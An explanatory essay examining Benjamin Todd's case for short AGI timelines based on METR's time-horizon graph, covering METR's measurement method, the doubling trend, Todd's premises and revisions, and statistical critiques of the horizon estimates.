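# Benjamin Todd's case for short AGI timelines from METR's time-horizon graph

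## What METR's graph measures and how it became famous

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what the leading AI models can do and whether those abilities could become dangerous. It was founded in 2023 and has about 30 staff. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star, reports that most of METR's money comes from private philanthropies, and that the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. In March 2025 METR published a graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs for the same task. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

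Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote the same week that the graph was "perhaps the most important single piece of evidence for short timelines". "Short timelines" here means the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely, or at least quite possible, by about 2030. Definitions of AGI vary; in 2026 Todd defined it as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. How well a graph of task lengths supports such a forecast depends a good deal on what its vertical axis measures, which is less obvious than it looks.

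### How METR computes a time horizon

AI researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which each model gets a percentage score. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. Models score near zero on a new benchmark, and a few years later the best ones score near 100%, which researchers call saturation. Researchers then move to a harder test with its own scale. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, a co-author of METR's paper, explained that METR wanted a single scale that would cover many years of models, and METR chose human working time as the unit.

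*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 single-step software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, written for the paper so that even GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would get some right. In one, the task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and one of the files is named "credentials". Another 97 tasks, which take from one minute to 30 hours, come from HCAST, METR's set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. A typical task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each fixed at eight hours. In one, the task is to repair a neural network whose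 embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words) are in scrambled order. A program scores every task.

METR then timed people doing the tasks. For the longer ones, it hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gave them the same computing environment as the models, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. Its own employees did the seconds-long tasks on a purpose-built web app, because ordinary timing overhead would have been much longer than a two-second answer. The paper uses more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, plus researchers' estimates for 21 HCAST tasks. A task's official length is generally the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If one expert takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, compared with 75 minutes for an ordinary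 average.

That calculation leaves out failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues think the official lengths of the hardest tasks may therefore be too short. They also calculated a time horizon for their human testers and got only about an hour and a half. They attribute this largely to a payment scheme that made it worthwhile to guess or give up early and move on to the next task.

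The people METR times are also new to the code they work on. METR tested how much this matters on a handful of real issues from one of its own software repositories, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix that took a maintainer five minutes took a contractor 81. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements, advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

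METR gives the models the same tasks, connecting each model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. In the 2025 paper, METR ran each model about eight times per task. It counts each run as a success or failure. When a task produces a graded score, METR bases the pass mark on human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The models' success rate fell steadily as the time humans needed for a task rose. A straight line through average success rates against the logarithm of human time has an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

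For each model the researchers next fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's human time. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length in human expert time at which the curve predicts success half the time. β sets how sharply success drops with each doubling of task length. METR adapted the approach from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Exam designers estimate a question's difficulty from how test-takers do on it, but METR instead sets a task's difficulty in advance, using the time it takes humans.

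Take a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.7. To find its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, set p to 0.8. Then β(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task must be almost exactly two doublings shorter than an hour, which is about 15 minutes. The same curve gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
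|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

So the choice of success rate greatly changes the headline number. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which in this formula means a β between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. Working from METR's results, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that, as a rule of thumb, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. An employer would probably care more about the 99% horizon, but nobody can measure that well yet. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with errors in well under 1% of them. If even 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon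 could come out as zero.

### The seven-month doubling

The graph plots each model's 50% horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. GPT-2, at the bottom left, has a horizon of two seconds. GPT-4, from 2023, could manage tasks of a few minutes. The best model in the March 2025 release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about an hour. METR reported that the models of that time almost never failed on tasks under four minutes and succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks over about four hours.

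The time horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out six years later. That is a factor of 1,800, or just under 11 doublings, at a little under seven months per doubling. The regression over all the leading models gives a similar doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Using 80% horizons instead gives 204 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single point on it. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy for AI, the graph overstates every model's horizon, which raises the line without changing its slope. An error in the level also affects the forecast less than one might expect. If every horizon on the graph were ten times too long, each milestone would arrive roughly two years later than projected, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings.

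The paper extends the trend line to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029 for software tasks. The uncertainty range of about two years accounts for noise in the data, but not for a change in the trend or for possible differences between real work and the test tasks. The trend may already have been changing. In METR's announcement of 19 March, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a line fitted to only the 2024 and 2025 models brought the date forward by about two and a half years. METR tested OpenAI's o3 the following month, and the revised paper puts its time horizon at 110 minutes, above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues published that revision at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, with "Long Tasks" in the title changed to "Long Software Tasks".

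### Human hours, and only some of the tasks

The graph measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. The most common mistake is to read a two-hour horizon as two hours of unsupervised work by the AI. An AI agent that finishes a two-hour task in 20 minutes gets the same credit as one that takes the full two hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up.

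A model with a two-hour horizon may still be unable to do some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On test tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular two-hour job may be much higher or lower.

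Many short tasks don't add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up. For long tasks, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

METR's tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* argues that the time a task takes people can't fully explain how hard it is for a machine, since models fail some spatial reasoning and everyday physics puzzles that people solve at a glance, yet quickly complete tasks that take people far longer.

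### "The most important graph in AI"

METR announced the result on 19 March 2025, on its website and on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. Garrison Lovely (2025) covered it for Nature the same day in *AI could soon tackle projects that take humans weeks*, with a subheading that mentioned researchers wary of long-term predictions. In the LessWrong comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts, called it "probably the most important single piece of evidence about AGI timelines right now" and said he expected the doublings to come faster and faster.

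Todd's Substack post appeared within the week. It has a sentence about short timelines that is close to Kokotajlo's, and it calls METR's graph "the most important graph for forecasting AI right now". 80,000 Hours then presented its podcast interview with Beth Barnes, whom it introduces as METR's founder and chief executive, as Barnes "on the most important graph in AI right now". The host, Rob Wiblin, had recorded the interview on 17 February 2025, a month before the paper came out. In it, Barnes gives the doubling time as something like six months, with a plausible range of three months to a year.

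The graph also drew early objections. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepted that METR had made no claim about tasks in general, but complained that people sharing the graph on social media were making one. He thought this generalization was especially unsafe because developers had probably been generating extra training data aimed at software benchmarks.

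Over the next year the graph became much more widely known. By April 2026, according to The Star, Wall Street investors were poring over it for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or running out, and AI companies were competing for the highest score. The article said it might be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market. Barnes told the reporter that METR had not expected such a clear trend.

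Early in 2026, MIT Technology Review called METR's graph "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, one of the paper's authors, told the magazine that people were reading too much into it in various ways. In March, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) wrote in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that a measure which becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". The first myth he listed was that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

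Both labels were still in use in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), repeated the warning that people often misread the original plot, but gave that plot's doubling time as four months instead of seven. A day later, Ramez Naam used the "most important chart" label to criticize METR in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), citing figures from inside OpenAI and Google that he considers far below what the trend implies. At the end of the month, a LessWrong user called ErnestScribbler introduced a statistical re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), by telling readers "You've all seen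 it" and recalling that the graph has been called "the most important chart in the world".

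## Todd's argument, premise by premise

A doubling time isn't yet a forecast of AGI. Todd supplied the rest of the argument twice in March 2025, briefly in his Substack post and at length in an article for 80,000 Hours. He revised the article in October 2026, and it now stands as 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. He doesn't number his premises, but there are four of them:

1. The length of the tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024.
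2. It will probably keep growing until about 2028, because computing power and research effort will.
3. An AI that completes multi-week tasks would work much like a digital employee, and could do a good deal of AI research.
4. AI that does AI research could make AI progress speed up. Without it, progress will slow around 2030 as money, chips, power and researchers run short.

Todd thinks the trend has to reach AI that can do research before the growth in money, chips and people ends, which leaves only a few years.

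### From one hour to two weeks

In the Substack post, Todd projected that AI would succeed at multi-week tasks half the time by late 2028, and at half of all multi-month projects two years later. Those figures follow from METR's seven-month doubling time. The end of 2028 is 45 months after March 2025, which allows 6.4 doublings and turns a one-hour time horizon into about 86 hours, or just over two 40-hour weeks. Another two years adds 3.4 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by nearly 11, to about 930 hours, or five and a half working months.

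Todd also pointed out that the line had been steeper over the previous year, and suggested that the new reasoning models might be the cause. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time for the 2024 models at 143 days. At that pace, the horizon at the end of 2028 would be nearly 800 hours instead of 86. The shallower line would take almost two more years to reach that level.

Todd added that by late 2028 AI would do multi-day tasks with close to 100% reliability. METR's measurements don't support that. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 86 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two or three working days.

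### Why the doublings should last until 2028

Todd thought the trend would more likely than not continue until 2028, mainly because he expected the inputs to AI progress to keep growing until then. In the longer 2025 article, he estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, while algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year. Together, these gave a twelvefold yearly increase in what AI researchers call effective compute. At that rate, by about 2028 developers could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Such a model might cost $10 billion to train, which Google, Microsoft and Meta could each afford from annual profits of $50–100 billion.

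He also expected specific improvements to let AI handle longer tasks. Agents that use the web were bad at seeing what was on a computer screen, a major weakness that training on more images and video should reduce. Better reasoning should help them plan and stick to a goal. Developers could also train agents on whole tasks, such as making a purchase, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes them more likely. Each completed task would then provide training data for the next model.

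Small gains in reliability can greatly increase the length of tasks an agent can complete. Todd's example is booking a hotel, which takes tens of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row about one time in ten. At 99% per step, it will succeed about four times in five. If any mistake ruins the job, an agent has an even chance of completing about seven steps at 90% reliability and about 69 at 99%, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows tasks about ten times as long.

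Todd thought the line might even bend upward. An AI that can do multi-month tasks may already have every skill it needs for multi-year ones, and past some level of reliability it could keep working indefinitely.

Todd has no formula that converts effective compute into hours of human work, so the seven-month doubling time comes entirely from METR's trend line. He argues that the labs won't run out of money or chips before 2028, which would rule out one way for the trend to end. It could still end if the same inputs stop increasing the length of tasks AI can complete.

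### Why capable AI had automated so few jobs

By early 2025, AI models could answer discrete science and maths questions better than many human experts, yet knowledge work had changed little. Todd thought the graph explained this. A model with a one-hour horizon can be very clever and still not be much use as an employee, because most valuable work doesn't consist of well-defined, hour-long tasks. People have to work out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues and keep projects going for days or weeks. Even getting a shelf installed involves choosing a design that fits the room, finding a contractor, agreeing on a price and checking the result, and Todd judged the AI of the time very bad at all of this.

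He returned to the subject in May 2026, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, which helps explain why image recognition has not put them out of work, despite long-standing predictions that it would. Todd reckoned that automating the routine part raises their productivity by perhaps 20% or 30%, which may lead hospitals to hire more of them. This explanation depends on how many kinds of task a job contains and would hold even if all of them were short, so the time horizon is only part of why jobs have survived.

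### Digital workers

If short horizons are what hold AI back, longer ones should change its economic role. A chatbot makes one worker slightly more productive, but a manager can direct an AI much like a member of staff if it can finish multi-week tasks on its own. Todd pictured managers hiring hundreds of these AIs at once.

Todd thought such AIs, with a little oversight, could probably also take on multi-year projects like a PhD thesis, because people can break those into chunks of weeks or months. But if long projects split up cleanly, hour-long chunks would work as well as month-long ones, and the models of March 2025 could already have produced the thesis. So part of the difficulty must be fitting the pieces together. Todd could reply, correctly, that longer chunks leave fewer joins for a human to supervise, but the human would still be doing some of the hardest work.

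Kwa and colleagues had their own reasons for extending their trend line to one month. They cite Richard Ngo, who in 2023 defined a "one-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for the task. Ngo expected such a system to exceed human performance at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to become useful after roughly a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as they do. But Kwa and colleagues distinguish their forecast, which covers only software, from Ngo's broader idea. Their date of mid-2029 is slightly later than the one in Todd's post.

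Todd's argument requires AI to be able to do AI research, but not to master most jobs first. He expected AI to be able to do this research early because the work happens entirely on computers, AI companies understand it better than any other job, and nothing stops them from using AI for it. METR also chose its tasks to be relevant to AI research, so their narrow range is less of a problem for this premise than for a claim about the whole economy.

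His other main evidence was a result on RE-Bench, the seven machine-learning research problems in METR's task set. Near the end of 2024, an agent built on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed human experts on these problems when both had two hours. With more time, the agent's scores levelled off while the humans kept improving and took the lead by around four hours. Todd wrote that this was the result that year most likely to have shortened the timelines of the forecasters he follows. In the longer article he called RE-Bench "perhaps the world's most important benchmark".

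RE-Bench and the graph aren't independent evidence, because both use these problems. But to pass one on the graph, an agent must match about eight hours of human work, so an agent that beats humans at two hours but loses to them at four will usually fail.

### Speed-up or slowdown around 2030

Todd imagined every human AI researcher with a team of ten digital engineers, each able to complete multi-week projects. He thought this could more than double the field's productivity and perhaps start a feedback loop in which better AI produces better digital researchers.

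Todd set out the mechanism in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published between the two versions of his main article. The feedback loop sustains itself only if doubling the research effort, with the number of chips held fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, whose work allows another doubling, and so on until the process reaches some other limit. Otherwise, each round gains less than the last and the process fades. Todd thinks the evidence from past research leaves both possibilities open, with a good chance that the returns are high enough.

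Todd takes the size of the effect from Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. Davidson's central estimate was three years of AI progress in one, and he thought ten was possible. Each year, algorithmic gains had been more than tripling the number of models that a given stock of chips could run. Three triplings is a 27-fold increase, so Todd calculated that three years of progress would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million within a year. Each worker would also be more capable.

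Without such help, Todd expected growth in computing power and in the research workforce to slow at some point between 2028 and 2032. He revised several of the figures in October 2026:

| Limit | March 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Ten times more than a $10 billion-class training run would take hundreds of billions in investment, above the big companies' annual profits | 100 times more compute than the models possible in 2028 would take trillions |
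| Chips | TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes all leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many; 50 times would be a huge challenge | AI chips already use about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity |
| Power | AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028; another tenfold increase would take 40% | Same figures |
| Researchers | OpenAI grew from about 300 staff in 2021 to 3,000; the field may need to double every one to three years | Same figures, with growth probably slowing in the early 2030s |

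Chips had become the tightest limit by the time of the revision. AI chip production had grown quickly by taking capacity from mobile phones, and one more doubling would use up what was left. After that, output would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Todd thinks world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly.

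Because Todd expects this slowdown, he thinks AGI is more likely to arrive early or late than in between. If the inputs grow fastest before 2030, the yearly chance of reaching AI that can do research is highest then and falls afterwards. But the limits in the table could shift. Todd accepts that trillions of dollars in AI revenue would pay for many more chip factories, since TSMC has invested only $150 billion over five years. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could also pay two or three times as much for it. AI that falls well short of automating research might therefore earn enough to postpone the slowdown.

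### The answer to the sceptics

In the longer 2025 article, Todd listed four sources of progress: bigger training runs, reinforcement learning for reasoning, longer thinking time, and better agents. He called progress in agents the most uncertain of the four, and the time-horizon graph was his main evidence that it would continue. He extended the trend to project that the horizon would grow from 30 minutes at the end of 2024 to six hours at the end of 2026, a doubling every 6.7 months.

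He also used the graph against what he considered the strongest case for scepticism. A sceptic can accept that AI will become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but argue that it will stay poor at long, ill-defined ones that need a lot of context. Nobody can quickly check the results of such work, so developers can't easily use it for reinforcement learning, and there is little of it in the training data. Much knowledge work is like this. If coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's output doesn't quite double. If the sceptic is right, AI would remain a tool, revenue wouldn't justify training runs above $10 billion, and progress would slow sharply after about 2028.

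Todd called METR's graph "the primary counterargument" to the sceptic. He reasoned that longer tasks require more understanding of context and more handling of abstract, complicated problems, so a rising horizon is evidence that AI is improving at what the sceptic thinks it can't do. He added that AI could probably handle a long task by splitting it into shorter ones. But the sceptic has already conceded that AI can do well-defined tasks, and every task on METR's graph is defined well enough for a program to score it. The graph is therefore evidence against the sceptic only to the extent that longer tasks are also vaguer.

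### The October 2026 revision

In the revised article, Todd describes the graph, rather than RE-Bench, as the most important benchmark, and changes "perhaps" to "likely". His argument nevertheless depends less on the graph than before. He now answers the sceptics with a range of evidence that AI is getting better at messy work and conceptual insight. When he asks where current trends lead, he discusses revenue first and the graph second.

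Todd calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game, because companies won't keep paying for AI that doesn't help them. 80,000 Hours puts the annualised revenue of frontier AI at about $100 billion, after more than four years of growth at over threefold a year. Another four years at a little over threefold would multiply it by 100, to $10 trillion around 2030. Todd thinks AI earning that much would be close to AGI, meaning AI that can do most remote work. He describes the $10 trillion threshold as an order-of-magnitude guess. It is just under a tenth of world GDP, while white-collar wages are about a quarter. Growth had also sped up, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and a rate of 5.5-fold in 2026. At the 2026 rate, revenue would reach $10 trillion in about 2.7 years.

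For the graph, Todd switched from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which he put at three hours in September 2026. By then, the best models' 50% horizons had passed 16 hours and exceeded METR's original scale. Getting from three hours to a 167-hour month takes 5.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% in 23 months, in August 2028, and multi-year tasks a year or two later. This forecast is much bolder than the one in the Substack post, which had AI succeeding on two-week tasks half the time at the end of 2028. Most of the difference comes from the doubling time. With seven-month doublings from the same three hours, AI wouldn't reach a month at 80% until early 2030.

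Todd thinks that a model with a one-month horizon may well be about as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, and that companies could run millions of copies of it. But he writes that a model that can do year-long coding tasks could probably do messier knowledge work lasting days or weeks, which would be close to AGI but not quite there.

Todd also had more direct evidence about AI research than in 2025. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated boost to coding from AI rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the current boost at AI companies at about two times and calculated that it would reach 20 times in 2028 if the trend continued. In the group's modelling, that would be enough to noticeably speed up AI progress.

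Todd's odds are for three scenarios, assuming no major pause in AI development:

- **Fast, 40%.** AI capable of transforming society arrives within the next few years, perhaps as early as 2027.
- **Medium, 30%.** It hasn't arrived by 2029 and progress begins to slow, but it comes before 2036. AI that automates coding is still likely in the early 2030s, and AI better than human experts could follow a year later or take three to ten years.
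- **Other, 30%.** This includes a long scenario in which AI gets much better at well-defined tasks but can't do long, ill-defined work, and life looks fairly normal for decades.

He calls these numbers very rough and says they can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so the fast scenario could be from 15% to 65%. In 2025 he had put the chance of transformative AI by around 2030 at about 50%, with daily swings between 30% and 80%. The scenarios don't match exactly, but a much faster trend on METR's graph hadn't made him more confident of an early arrival. He does put the chance of AGI itself by 2035 above 50%, and he considers any estimate under 10% for AGI before 2030 clearly overconfident.

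His view had fluctuated in the meantime. In the 80,000 Hours article on feedback loops, he predicted that nobody would build an automated coder in 2027. He also thought it quite likely that progress would slow after 2028 and that AI would begin to automate its own research in the 2030s. In February 2026, forecasters whose records he respected told him there might be a 10% chance of this automation starting that year. He told Qureshi he had been "pretty shocked".

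To support the fast scenario, Todd cites the AI Futures Project, which expects an automated coder between about 2027 and 2030. The group defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, so its forecast isn't fully independent support for what Todd infers from the graph.

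## Whether the trend has held and can continue

In his longer 2025 article, Todd projected a six-hour horizon for the end of 2026. The best models passed six hours by February 2026 and reached about a working week by November. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from one hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. AI therefore improved on METR's tasks much faster than the long-run trend implied, though it is harder to say how much faster because METR changed its tasks twice in that period.

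### From one hour to a working week

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task set, TH1, with a larger one called TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These are the horizons of some leading models on TH1.1:

| Added to METR's page | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
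| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Too few long tasks to say |

GPT-5's horizon on TH1 had been 2 hours 17 minutes, so its estimate rose by more than an hour although the model hadn't changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling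 time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR didn't retest the earliest models.

The first three rows of the table also predate a correction that the Opus 4.6 figure includes. Until 3 March 2026, METR's curve-fitting software penalised steep success curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to a METR research note from that month.

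By then TH1.1 was close to saturation. It had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and when METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can't determine from the test whether its horizon is, say, 20 hours or 60.

METR responded with TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace. But the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so the "week" is largely a judgment about how long people would need.

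### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, made a forecast that was also too low. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She extended the long-run trend from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon, which gave slightly under 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent speed-up was real.

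METR's result for Opus 4.6 came out five weeks later. By 5 March, Cotra had called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she noted that the model had at least once solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and that it solved four of them reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours.

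A work week is about 40 hours, which is the top of her January range and well below 100. This suggests that her January forecast was less wrong than she thought in March, but it doesn't settle which forecast was better, because TH2 is a different test and the year had six weeks left. Todd's table, which stayed close to the seven-month trend for two years, was off by much more.

### How firm the numbers are

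METR had timed people successfully on only five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 and used estimates for the rest. According to the March note, where real times exist to check them against, four in five estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Individual human attempts aren't much better, at a factor of three. In data this noisy, the longest recorded times are disproportionately likely to be too high. That inflates the horizons of the best models, which depend most on those tasks.

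The horizon estimates also depend on which curve is fitted to the results. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. When a METR researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

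A few tasks can also change a model's measured time horizon substantially. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes mainly from removing the five RE-Bench problems in that set. One of these is the problem with the scrambled embeddings, which Opus 4.5 solved half the time and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and the researcher thought the scores looked legitimate.

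Using only private tasks and correcting for noise in the human times lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. These corrections mostly affect the newest models, so they change the slope of the trend as well as its level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year before Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of one hour. A rise from one hour to 12 hours over that period implies a doubling time of a little over three months, while a rise to 5 hours 20 minutes implies just under five months, still well below seven. The researcher considered the noise correction very uncertain, and nearly all the alternatives he tried stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals.

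The 80% horizon, which Todd used in his October 2026 revision, is no more certain. METR pointed out in January that it isn't a separate measurement, because one curve with two parameters has to fit both easy and hard tasks. A model that improves on tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. The alternative curves mostly raise the 80% horizon, in some cases doubling it. If Todd's three hours should have been six, his month-long milestone would arrive about four months earlier, the time it takes the horizon to double once.

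### What outside statisticians found

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, and used the same curve for all the models, allowing it to rise or level off but not fall. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

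Their curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the best models crossed most of the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the end of 2024, so some of the speed-up that Todd noticed in March 2025 may have come from the tasks. That doesn't explain the growth since then, from one hour to more than 12.

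In November 2026 ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times could affect the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two human testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. METR's noise correction has the opposite effect, so it isn't obvious that the published horizons are too long overall.

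METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for a typical expert, and the graph would understate recent growth and overstate the doubling time.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical analysis of the TH1.1 results, fits four different growth curves to them. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. Choosing among them takes some knowledge of what is driving the growth.

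### Why growth might slow

Todd himself raised the objection that reinforcement learning may stop working as tasks get longer. An agent gets a pass-or-fail result soon after attempting a short coding task. On a month-long project, it might need hundreds of times as much computation to get one result, and far fewer such projects have a clear standard for success. If recent progress came mainly from training on tasks that a program can score, developers could run out of useful tasks.

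Developers also can't keep expanding reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing budgets, as they could when it was a small part of the computing used to train a model. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much of it without buying more chips, but giving it the entire budget after that would only double it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the release of TH1.1, predicts for this reason that in 2026 or 2027 growth will fall back from tenfold a year. Its author nevertheless gives a median estimate of three years to AGI.

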